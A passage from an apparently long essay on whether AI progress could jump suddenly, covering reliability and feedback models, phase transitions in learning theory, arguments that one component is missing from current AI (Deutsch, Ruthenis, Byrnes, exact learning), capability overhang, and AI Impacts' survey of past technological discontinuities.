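|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | 12% |
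| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 75% |

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites earlier research for the general result that a capability can seem to emerge suddenly when it depends on the product of smoothly improving skills.

The simplest model of a missing component may be a system that gets 90 percent of steps right and then gains a checker that finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Reliability per step rises to 99 percent, and success on 100-step tasks goes from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3. Tests made up only of 100-step tasks would show a dramatic jump. If the tests also included short and very long tasks, the average success rate would rise from 12 to 42 percent, which is a large gain but not a jump from total failure to complete success.

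The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that mistakes can't be corrected. In many real tasks, a worker can notice a mistake later and go back to fix it, so the chance of success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If the same misunderstanding causes most of the errors, the steps aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply.

### Improvements that lead to more improvements

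Suppose that each improvement to an AI system makes possible $r$ further improvements of the same size, each of which makes possible $r$ more. If $r$ is below 1, the total from one initial improvement is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The total is 2 when $r$ is 0.5, 10 when $r$ is 0.9 and 100 when $r$ is 0.99. At $r = 1$ it grows without limit. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold, where each fission causes one more fission on average.

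A small change in $r$ can therefore make an enormous difference to the total, but only after many rounds. After 100 rounds, a system with $r = 0.99$ has accumulated about 63 units of improvement and one with $r = 1.01$ about 170. After 1,000 rounds, the figures are about 100 and 2 million. No single round contains a jump, and how sudden the growth looks depends on whether a round takes an hour or a year. The series assumes that $r$ stays fixed, but $r$ would fall if recalcitrance rose, as Benthall argues it may.

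### Phase transitions in simple networks

Around 1990, physicists found abrupt learning in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. One example is a perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum is positive. Suppose every weight must be +1 or −1, and a "teacher" perceptron of the same kind labels random examples. The learner may choose any weights that fit all the examples so far.

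Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, analyze this by counting how many wrong perceptrons remain. One that errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs survives $m$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $N$ weights, let $\alpha = m/N$ be the number of examples per weight, and let $e^{N s(\varepsilon)}$ be roughly the number of perceptrons with error $\varepsilon$. The average number of survivors at that error is then about

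$$e^{\,N\left[\,s(\varepsilon) + \alpha \ln(1-\varepsilon)\,\right]}$$

A large network has a huge number of survivors with that error if the bracket is positive, and probably none if it is negative. As examples accumulate, the largest error a survivor can have falls slowly to about 25 percent. Then, at 1.448 examples per weight, the bracket becomes negative for every error above zero, and only the teacher's own weights remain.

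The learner cannot approach the answer gradually, because perceptrons close to the teacher are rare and easy to detect. A perceptron that differs from the teacher in one of 10,000 weights still gets about 0.6 percent of inputs wrong. There are only 10,000 such perceptrons, and at the critical number of examples each has a probability of about $10^{-40}$ of fitting them all. Far more perceptrons differ from the teacher in a large share of their weights, so some of those keep fitting the examples for longer.

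Haussler and colleagues prove that beyond 1.448 examples per weight, any learner that fits all the examples has zero error, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, had already proved such a transition with a looser figure of 2.0821. Both figures are upper limits on where error reaches zero, so error could in principle decline smoothly to zero before then. Haussler and colleagues warn that a jump in their bound need not mean a jump in the true curve. But a less rigorous method from physics predicts an actual jump at 1.245 examples per weight, and the results of exhaustive computer searches of networks with up to 32 weights are consistent with this prediction.

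They calculate the true behavior for another problem. A learner sees lists of random yes-or-no values and considers rules of the form "answer yes if these particular values are all yes." The correct rule is to answer yes every time. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining values that a rule could require. If each list has a million values, about eight remain after 17 examples, and a rule that requires all eight is wrong more than 99 percent of the time. After 24 examples, usually none remain and the error is zero. The worst rule that still fits the data therefore goes from almost always wrong to perfect in about seven examples.

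If the correct answer is instead always no, the same learner with the same set of rules improves gradually. Whether progress is sudden therefore depends on the problem as well as the learning method.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, show that in networks whose weights and responses vary smoothly, error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. Networks that are not smooth can jump from poor to perfect performance if they are able to represent the correct rule exactly. The ±1 perceptron meets both conditions, but large neural networks normally have weights that vary almost continuously, and nobody expects them to contain a perfect rule for predicting text. The result for smooth networks describes only the later part of the learning curve, though, so error could still drop suddenly earlier on.

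Evidence from practical learning problems is limited. The 2021 review *The Shape of Learning Curves* describes phase transitions in various theoretical models but mentions few real applications in which a learning curve visibly levels off and then falls again.

### Singular learning theory

In modern networks, many different settings of the weights compute the same function, which also allows jumps. Statisticians call such models singular. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe them, and *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) lists neural networks among the examples. The posterior of a regular model gradually narrows to a bell curve around the best parameters, but the posterior of a singular model can move from one region of parameter space to a completely different one.

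The theory gives each region a score called its free energy. With $n$ examples it is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n + c$$

$L$ is the lowest average loss in the region, $c$ is roughly constant, and the posterior favors the region with the lowest $F$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures complexity. In a regular model it is half the number of parameters, and in a singular one it is usually lower, because many combinations of parameters make no difference. When the number of examples $n$ is small, a simple solution with a high loss can have the lowest $F$. Since $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, a more complex solution that fits better has the lower $F$ once $n$ passes some critical value.

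Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked this in a tiny network trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct them. Its solutions look like regular polygons when plotted. The pentagon represents only five of the six numbers, with a learning coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.069. The hexagon represents all six, with a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and saw the switch between 600 and 700.

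This confirms the theory in one small case, but "jump" is a strong word for the change. Going from 1 percent to 99 percent takes about 13 bits of evidence, as in the digits example. Here the difference in loss provides at most 0.03 bits per example, so by the formula the full changeover takes more than 400 examples. The changeover lowers the loss by 30 percent.

The theorem is also about Bayesian learning from a growing dataset, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which corrects errors gradually. Chen and colleagues note that a Bayesian transition may never happen in training if the two regions are far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them. When they trained the network, they saw sudden drops in loss, but never the switch from pentagon to hexagon. They conjecture that the transitions seen in training usually have a Bayesian counterpart.

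Later work has extended the theory without closing this gap. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later abruptly learns to handle new ones. They derive formulas for $\lambda$ in small networks that learn a kind of arithmetic, and argue that the general solution is simpler than memorization and so gets more of the posterior. But the dataset doesn't grow during grokking, so they warn against treating the number of examples in the theory as training time. The theory can rank the solutions, but it doesn't predict when training will move from one to another.

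Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the timing of these transitions using a chemistry formula for reaction speed. Of 500 small networks, 168 grokked, and the time they took varied with the change in free energy in the predicted direction, but only weakly. In a second experiment, the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect transitions.

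In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theory for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. They then trained an agent to find cheese on a grid, with the cheese often in the top-left corner. At first the agent wandered up and left at random. Later it headed straight for the corner region, and finally it went directly to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, its performance improved sharply and its estimated complexity rose. This order fits the theory, since simpler, worse strategies came before more complex, better ones. However, all these jumps occurred within a single narrow task, and the theorem again concerns an idealized Bayesian process.

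### Why many small jumps can look smooth

Large language models improve smoothly on average as developers make them bigger, although some particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of both. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or "quanta," such as a fact or a method of adding numbers. A network has either learned a piece or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The chance that a random example calls for the $k$-th piece is

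$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is now a positive number that sets how quickly usefulness declines. Suppose that learning a piece lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the examples that need it. A network that has learned the first $n$ pieces then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a\sum_{k \le n} p_k + b\sum_{k > n} p_k \;\approx\; a + C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Each piece arrives all at once, yet the average falls along a smooth curve because later pieces matter on fewer and fewer examples.

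Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism with a dataset of 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to say whether a particular three digits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Someone who knows only two of the three digits can still only guess. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the most common subtask made up about 35 percent of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05 percent. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, but the overall loss fell smoothly because they learned different subtasks at different training times and network sizes.

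They also looked at a family of real language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Predictions of some words improved sharply at one model size, but most improved at several sizes, which could mean that they depend on many pieces. It could equally mean that learning is gradual and there are no indivisible pieces. Michaud and colleagues say that assuming learning is discrete is probably their riskiest assumption. Some of the sharp changes may also be noise, because there was only one training run per size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the mathematical model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time.

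So the quanta model is well supported for the artificial dataset and much less so for language. Its main lesson about a general jump is that if skills are learned at different times, average performance rises smoothly even when each skill improves very suddenly. This doesn't require every skill to be discrete. In the model, skills are also learned far apart. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth piece needs about 630 times as much data as the first, and the thousandth needs 25 times as much as the hundredth.

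### What would make the jumps coincide

According to Michaud and colleagues, performance on a task rises sharply if the task depends on a single piece, or if the pieces it needs are close together in the order of learning. A jump to general ability would require such sharp rises on a very large number of tasks at the same time.

A sudden gain could occur if many skills share a missing piece. The quanta model treats the pieces as independent, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some may depend on others. Suppose each of 1,000 skills needs one piece of its own and one that they all share. If a system has already learned 900 of the individual pieces when it learns the shared one, it gains 900 skills at once. If it has learned only 50, it gains 50 at once and the rest one by one as it learns their individual pieces.

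Better reliability could also improve performance on many tasks at once, as the checker did, but only if the tasks were of similar length. Otherwise they would go from failure to success at different levels of reliability. Feedback between improvements could speed up progress on everything, but over many rounds rather than in one step.

A shared missing piece therefore seems the most promising route to a general jump. But training strengthens whatever reduces error now. If a piece is useless without the shared one, nothing in training favors producing it in advance, so the 900 individual pieces must already be useful for something else. This is possible, since a language model learns facts and methods because they help it predict text, and some of these might also serve for planning or invention if it had the right extra mechanism. But the more of these pieces a system has, the more it should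 already be able to do without the shared one, which leaves less for a jump to add.

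## The argument that one component is missing

Several thinkers believe current AI systems lack a shared piece of this kind, but they disagree about what it is. David Deutsch thinks it is the ability to create explanations. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, thinks it is a mechanism for building new abstractions. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks it is the learning algorithm of the human cortex. A group at Google DeepMind blames the goal of statistical learning itself. Deutsch and Ruthenis both draw on the theory of computation, where adding one part can turn a limited machine into a universal one.

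### How one part makes a computer universal

A machine that reads symbols one at a time, and whose only memory is which of 1,000 internal states it is in, cannot check for every length whether a run of opening brackets is followed by an equally long run of closing brackets. There are 1,001 possible numbers of opening brackets from 0 to 1,000, so at least two of them, say 400 and 700, must leave the machine in the same state. From then on it treats the two cases alike. If it accepts 400 closing brackets after 400 opening ones, it also wrongly accepts 400 after 700.

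A machine with a stack, an unlimited pile of notes of which it can read only the top one, can check whether brackets match. It adds a note for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and checks that the pile is empty at the end. It still cannot check that a run of a's, a run of b's and a run of c's all have the same length. With a second stack and the right rules, it can run any program, and a third stack would not let it compute anything new. The rules can be very simple. Mathematicians have designed a universal machine with four states and six symbols, so its table of rules has at most 24 entries.

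Universality in this sense is a threshold that a machine can cross in one step. But crossing it doesn't make the machine good at anything, because someone still has to find the right program. Suppose the program for some task is 100 bits long and the only way to find it is to try every candidate. There are about $10^{30}$ candidates, so a computer that tested a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* draws the same distinction when it defines a universal learning machine as a general computer with a universal learning algorithm and a prior over models. Adding the second stack provides the computer but not the learning algorithm or the prior.

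Neural networks can have the same problem. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which transformers failed to learn to solve simple logic problems, although they were large enough to represent the solution. The transformers scored perfectly on new problems from the generator that had produced their training data, but did no better than chance on problems from a different generator.

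The sharp threshold also requires unlimited memory, which no physical machine has. A stack with room for 1,000 notes can handle 1,000 opening brackets, and each further note allows one more. In practice, the gain depends on how much memory the designer attaches. Adding room for a billion notes at once would still be a very large step, so the analogy supports the claim that a small addition can greatly widen what a system can do. It does not show how soon the system would learn to use the addition.

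### Deutsch's jump to universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that many systems have become universal in a single step. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits can express any whole number if a digit's place determines its value. He thinks humans made a similar jump when they became able to create explanations, and that they can now understand anything that can be explained. If a problem needs more speed or memory than a brain has, people can use computers or pencil and paper.

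Deutsch suspects that any true AI would also be a universal explainer. Creativity, consciousness and related traits seem to have arrived together in humans, and he knows of no good argument that a machine could acquire them separately. He therefore expects AI to arrive in one jump from something much less powerful, though he calls this a tentative assumption. On this view, a chatbot that gets better at imitating people is not getting any closer to true AI. According to the summary of his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

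Deutsch's argument rests partly on a theory of knowledge. The introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) explains that he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that scientific theories are "bold conjectures," which evidence can test but not produce. His 2012 essay *Creative blocks* argues that the special ability of human brains is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities," and says that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. Deutsch is nevertheless sure that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain.

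In the essay, Deutsch argues against induction, the idea that people derive theories by assuming the future will resemble the past. He had seen thousands of calendars, all with years beginning with "19." A mind that simply extended the pattern would have been surprised when the first "20" appeared, but he was not.

Bayesians reply that this describes a very poor statistical learner. Suppose a learner sees whole years instead of their first two digits, and compares two hypotheses. One is that every year is 19 followed by two random digits. The other is that the number goes up by one each year. Each new year is 100 times more probable under the second hypothesis, so ten new years favor it by a factor of $10^{20}$. Even if the second hypothesis had prior odds of one in a billion, it would now be favored by 100 billion to one, and it correctly predicts that 2000 follows 1999.

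But the years from 1900 to 1999 also fit a third hypothesis, that the last two digits return to 00 after 99 while the 19 stays. No data from that century can distinguish this from ordinary counting, so a learner has to rely on its prior or on experience of counting elsewhere, where 100 follows 99. Deutsch could add that somebody had to think of counting before any evidence could support it. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by considering every program from the start, but nobody can run it. A practical learner must search for good hypotheses, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how. Deutsch has identified a gap in the Bayesian account, but he hasn't shown that statistical learning can't fill it.

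He also argues that nobody can write a specification for creativity. A programmer who listed the acceptable explanations of dark matter would already have created them, so the program would contribute nothing new. One reply is that recognizing a good answer is often much easier than producing one. A program could generate hypotheses and test their consequences against the data without anyone knowing the answer beforehand. This works where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, but less well in physics, where an unlimited number of bad theories also fit the data.

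One can agree with Popper and still reject Deutsch's conclusion about machine learning. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) reject induction as the basis of science but deny that neural networks depend on it. Training measures a network's errors, changes its weights and keeps the improvements, while an outer loop tries different training settings. They see this as variation and selection, the same process as conjecture and test.

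Nielson and Elton agree with Deutsch that ordinary statistical models lack "reach." For example, even a properly random sample of swans in 16th-century Europe would have been entirely white, because the black ones lived in Australia. A weakness of their own account is that it defines variation and selection so broadly that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, qualifies by trying one direction after another until nothing blocks its way. So we can't determine whether a network could come up with a theory of gravity just from the fact that it learns by variation and selection.

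### Whether generality is all or nothing

Ruthenis argued in 2023 that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He also tried to explain how language models can seem general without being so. For example, a language model can solve an equation whose variable is a nonsense word. Ruthenis suggests that training has given the model a module with an empty slot for the variable's name. Higher-level modules solve equations and handle mathematical reasoning in general, while others handle philosophy or imitate an author's style, all with slots of their own. In his account, these modules together can handle almost any request, but the model can't make new ones because only training does that. A general mind would build new abstractions itself, then build more on top of them.

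In this theory, the sudden event is the completion of the mechanism that builds abstractions. A leap in ability might come somewhat later, because at first the mechanism might have little computing power or the rest of the system might rarely use it. Ruthenis compares the process to grokking because the mechanism would take shape slowly before it had any visible effect.

One critic replied that if generality resembles Turing completeness, the threshold may be extremely low. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Its eight rules are enough to make it Turing complete. The critic suggested that the neural networks of the 1990s had perhaps already crossed the threshold for generality, and that everything since has been gradual improvement. Ruthenis answered that the mechanism needs a critical mass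 of concepts and problem-solving habits to work on. Otherwise, researchers would have succeeded last century with hand-written rules.

That answer weakens the analogy, because Rule 110 needs no critical mass. It also again allows for gradual progress, since a learner accumulates concepts little by little.

Rohin Shah, lead author on Google DeepMind's paper about approximate continuity, made a related point in an exchange with Ruthenis. Shah agreed that universality is binary but expected the quantities it depends on, such as the complexity and generality of what a system has learned, to rise fairly smoothly. A system would become universal when these passed some level, without any jump in ability at that moment. Shah thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal.

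Ruthenis replied that crossing the threshold makes a system self-sustaining, because it no longer needs outside feedback to improve its methods and can advance by building on its own abstractions. Shah granted that this would create a new feedback loop, but saw no clear reason for it to be much more powerful than existing ones, such as AI tools that help researchers build better AI. Ruthenis argued that it would be, because existing data may contain enough evidence for many discoveries that nobody has made. As evidence, Ruthenis pointed to AI that had predicted the shapes of proteins better than any method people had designed by hand. A system that could extract such discoveries by thinking would not have to wait for experiments.

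Shah and Ruthenis could both be partly right, as the chain-reaction series from the previous section suggests. The threshold at $r = 1$ is binary, but systems just above and just below it differ greatly only after many rounds. The existence of a threshold therefore doesn't determine how sudden the change would be.

Shah also asked whether humans have the property. If they do, the jump might end at or below human ability, and developers could study the resulting system before building a stronger one. Ruthenis said that nearly all humans have it, but that brain size and limited control over their instincts hold them back. A machine need not stop at the same point. A weak general system might also look like a very good narrow one, so its developers might keep scaling it up without realizing that it was general.

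### A large insight or a small last part

The missing component could be a major discovery or a minor adjustment. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on an AI safety wiki, describes the belief that intelligence is simple and understandable and that a few big breakthroughs will produce it. A companion page, *Missing gear for intelligence*, describes the possibility that the last piece is small but has a large effect. Finding a secret sauce would require a rare idea, whereas a team slightly ahead of its rivals might find a missing gear by routine tinkering.

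Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about sudden AI progress since the early 2000s, has written in support of both views, and the wiki finds his position ambiguous. He has stressed the importance of deep insights into the design of minds. But he has also pointed out that gears making up 2 percent of a machine's mass can account for far more than 2 percent of its performance. He has also argued that a project with a seven-day lead could become unbeatable, and a week is little time for a conceptual revolution.

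Yudkowsky himself noted a problem with applying the gear metaphor to evolution. Every ancestor of humans had to survive, so evolution can't have built a complete machine that sat idle until the last gear arrived. Training has a similar limitation, because it strengthens whatever reduces error now. Engineers, however, could train a vision network, a memory and a planner separately, and find that together they do little until someone works out how to connect them. A missing gear is therefore easier to imagine in a system assembled from modules than in a single network.

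Some versions of the argument don't depend on one specific missing component. An AI system might be useless for AI research until it can reliably automate some step. A small gain in ability would then produce a jump in usefulness, and the first team to have such a system would pull ahead.

Some people argue for a missing component by comparing the mathematician John von Neumann with a typical professor. Their brains must have had nearly the same design, so a few small changes might also make an enormous difference to an AI system. But von Neumann and the professor both already had general intelligence. The comparison therefore suggests that small changes could make a general system much better, but it provides little evidence about whether they could make a narrow system general.

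### Byrnes and the learning algorithm of the cortex

Byrnes (2025) gives perhaps the most detailed argument for a missing component. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm. With this one design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, although nothing in their evolutionary past had prepared them for such tasks. Nobody yet knows how the algorithm works. Byrnes concludes that researchers have yet to discover a far better algorithm than those behind language models.

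The algorithm also has to be fairly short, because the genome that encodes it is short. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which must describe the rest of the body as well. *Secret sauce for intelligence* puts the genome at about 750 megabytes, which is an upper limit on how much design a person is born with. But the programs that train language models are short too, and their most important ideas fit on a few pages. The genome's size is therefore a good reason to think that some compact learning algorithm can lead to general intelligence, but it doesn't suggest that today's algorithms are the wrong ones.

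Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need very little computation. He thinks training human-level AI will take less than a thousandth of the roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, and that the AI will run on something like a single gaming graphics card. One critic objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, these would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a high-end gaming card. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if a machine can do the brain's work with far fewer adjustable numbers than the brain has connections.

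Byrnes expects that once the new kind of AI had become clearly relevant to AGI, it would reach superintelligence within two years, after 30 person-years of research or less. In terms of Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would suddenly be low, so this fast progress doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a great deal of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond that. Language models become useful early because they begin by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like learner would have to work everything out from the beginning and might do nothing impressive until it was nearly as capable as a person.

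One objection is that weaker versions of the new method would come first, and that people would notice and improve them. Byrnes answers that these versions would have to compete with language models, so they would attract little money or attention until they could do something language models could not. On this view, the new method may well improve steadily for years while little noticed, and the capability of the best available system would jump when the new method overtook the old one.

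Byrnes argues that this is wrong only if something slows the new method down after it becomes impressive but before it becomes superhuman, and Byrnes can't think of anything that would. Failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that there is none, since developers of new technologies often meet obstacles they didn't foresee. A commenter similarly argued that the brain's algorithm probably involves many details that researchers would have to discover one by one.

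AI Impacts answers the "one algorithm" argument by saying that few simple inventions have caused a discontinuity, and that answer also applies here. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where people could make a lot of money, but lists some simple ideas that arrived surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but not that the idea will transform a field when someone finds it.

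Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the new algorithm themselves, as one more step in a gradual process of AI improving AI, and expects them to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine. Even if they did discover it, Byrnes says, this would make little difference to the main argument, which concerns what happens after the discovery.

### The case for exact learning

György and colleagues think the problem lies in what developers train their systems to do. Statistical learning aims for a low average error on inputs of a certain kind. Exact learning, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin defined in 1988, aims to be right on every possible input. If $\ell(x,\theta)$ is the loss on input $x$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs, the two approaches try to minimize

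$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\ell(x,\theta)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_{x}\, \ell(x,\theta)$$

The expression on the left is the average loss, and the one on the right is the worst loss on any input.

The difference can be huge even for simple problems. Suppose a learner sees random pairs of 50-bit numbers, each labeled yes or no. The correct rule might be "yes if the first number is at least as large as the second" or "yes if the first number is larger." These rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in $10^{15}$ random pairs. A learner that settles on the wrong rule has an almost perfect average score but gets every tie wrong.

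More generally, let $p$ be the probability that a random example distinguishes two rules. The chance that none of $n$ examples does so is

$$(1-p)^n \ge 1 - np$$

If $n$ is less than $1/(2p)$, this chance is more than one half, and a learner without a distinguishing example can only guess. It will therefore be wrong at least a quarter of the time for at least one of the two rules. In the example with 50-bit numbers, a learner needs at least 563 trillion random pairs to avoid this.

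A learner might happen to prefer the right rule from the start, but György and colleagues prove that many standard networks can't. Swapping the two numbers in every pair and reversing every label turns "at least as large" into "larger." A simple network usually begins training with no preference between one input position and another, or between yes and no, so it has no basis for choosing between the rules. Its lack of built-in assumptions makes it flexible, but here it also means the network needs more data.

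The result is very different when the examples are chosen carefully. György and colleagues prove that, for a learner that draws its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, some set of at most 202 examples is enough to teach the correct rule. Better data has a sudden and very large effect here, but whoever picks the examples has to know the rule already. More powerful learners generally need larger sets.

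They also trained a transformer on logic problems similar to those in the earlier experiment, but had it write out each step of its reasoning. It scored 100 percent on problems from the generator used in training and 99.9 percent on problems from the other generator. György and colleagues point out that 99.9 percent is still not exact. But the result came from changing the task within ordinary statistical training, without a new kind of learner.

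Raising the accuracy of each step from 99.9 to 100 percent could matter a great deal in long chains of reasoning, where small error rates add up. With perfect steps, chains of any length would succeed, so exact learning could produce a sudden gain across many deductive tasks. It is more doubtful that general intelligence requires exact learning, since people often make mistakes in logic. György and colleagues stress that even rare errors could be catastrophic if society gives AI systems more power, but this safety concern doesn't show that a system must be free of errors to be general.

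A system can also be reliable without being an exact learner. If a separate program checks every step of a proof, mistakes by the learned part slow the system down but never produce a false result. AI systems have since made major mathematical discoveries with computer-checked proofs. The difficulty is translating ordinary language into a form the checker can read. György and colleagues cite one translation system that was right 76 percent of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 46 percent on unfamiliar ones. They accept that existing methods might eventually become exact, or close enough for most purposes.

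### What the last component would inherit

The overhang argument is that even a crude version of the missing component might have a dramatic effect, because language models already know more than any person, can process far more text at once and work much faster. If they lack only this component, the first system to have it will also have those advantages and could be superhuman from the beginning. Ruthenis adds that developers train models with far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need, so a few steps of a single training run might separate the first general system from a superhuman one.

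The argument depends on how the new component combines with the old skills. Let $q$ be its quality compared with the same ability in a human, who scores 1, and let $S$ be the system's advantage in everything else. If the two multiply, performance is

$$\text{performance} = S \times q$$

With $S = 100$, the system overtakes humans when $q$ reaches only 0.01. The longer the component stays missing, the more $S$ grows and the lower this figure falls. But if the weakest ability limits the whole, then

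$$\text{performance} = \min(S, q)$$

and the system reaches human level only when the new component does, however large $S$ is.

Tasks probably vary in how far a strength in one component can make up for a weakness in another. Someone with mediocre ideas may still find an excellent one by testing a hundred times as many, but a surgeon with unsteady hands gains little from knowing more anatomy. The overhang argument is therefore most plausible for work such as mathematics or programming, where a system can try many ideas quickly and check the results.

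AI Impacts considers a similar argument about uneven skills. A self-driving car must be good enough at everything before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might suddenly improve. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and that such replacements are common but large discontinuities are rare. People also usually don't have to wait for a complete replacement, because they can combine the new technology with human abilities.

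The best reply to the overhang argument seems to be that if language models lack creativity, the people who use them can supply it. Researchers already combine their own ideas with a model's knowledge and speed, so some of the overhang is already in use. Part of it would remain, because a human partner works slowly and can't supervise a million copies at once.

According to AI Impacts, the ease of copying software doesn't by itself create a jump. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at little cost, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying would greatly magnify a jump that had some other cause. If Byrnes is right that the new kind of AI will have no nearly-as-good predecessor, this reply doesn't count against a jump.

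### What would change their minds

SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation on September 24, 2025, in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested to Deutsch that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. Altman asked whether a future GPT-8 would count as generally intelligent if it did so and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said it would, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. For Deutsch, thinking is mainly about choosing one's own motivations, so the explanation matters as well as the answer. Passing this test would be strong evidence against the idea that progress in AI is unrelated to AGI, but failing it would prove little, since almost every human would fail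 too.

Ruthenis says that if there were no threshold of generality, animals would differ more in how they think, and some would succeed through strategies that humans could not understand. People would also find much of the universe incomprehensible. Neither seems to be true, so Ruthenis infers that humans have crossed the threshold. But people may be unable to notice what they can't conceive of, so the lack of known examples of things humans can't understand is weaker evidence than it appears.

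Shah proposed testing this more directly by removing everything about a scientific field from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could reinvent the field. Ruthenis accepted that inventing a whole new science would prove generality, but thought that only a dangerously superhuman system could do it. A smaller discovery might just combine known ideas. The same doubt applies to the recent mathematical discoveries, and it makes the theory hard to refute with any system less capable than a genius.

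Byrnes offers a clearer test by predicting that language models will never be able to start a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. The prediction covers models with extra training, tools and supporting software, so success by any of these systems would disprove it. Byrnes admits that the prediction could be wrong and expected to find out quite soon.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued against Yudkowsky about sudden progress. According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, he would want data on software projects showing that some class of AI programs has broader uses and is more prone to large, isolated gains than other software. AI Impacts says it would find the "one algorithm" argument compelling if it had a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions. It would also need evidence that very simple inventions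 tend to cause discontinuities, and that its own search for past cases had somehow missed this.

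## Past technologies and human evolution as evidence

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) supplies much of the evidence for the forecaster's version of the Bayesian argument. A forecaster starts with prior odds of a jump and multiplies them by the Bayes factor for any evidence specific to AI. The prior odds depend on which past events the forecaster considers similar to AI. People who expect gradual progress usually point to earlier technologies, while people who expect a jump often point to human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a 2021 debate between the two camps, warns that there are enough possible comparisons to support any answer one wants.

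### A search for jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts listed inventions that might have caused a jump, using its own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from outsiders. For each one, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked for historical data on it. They then worked out how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new data point was.

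The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than 10 years, and 15 had one of more than 100 years. Some of the older data were too patchy to show how the trend would have continued, so the researchers also judged which jumps were "robust," meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. By this stricter standard, 12 trends (32 percent) had a jump of more than 100 years, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

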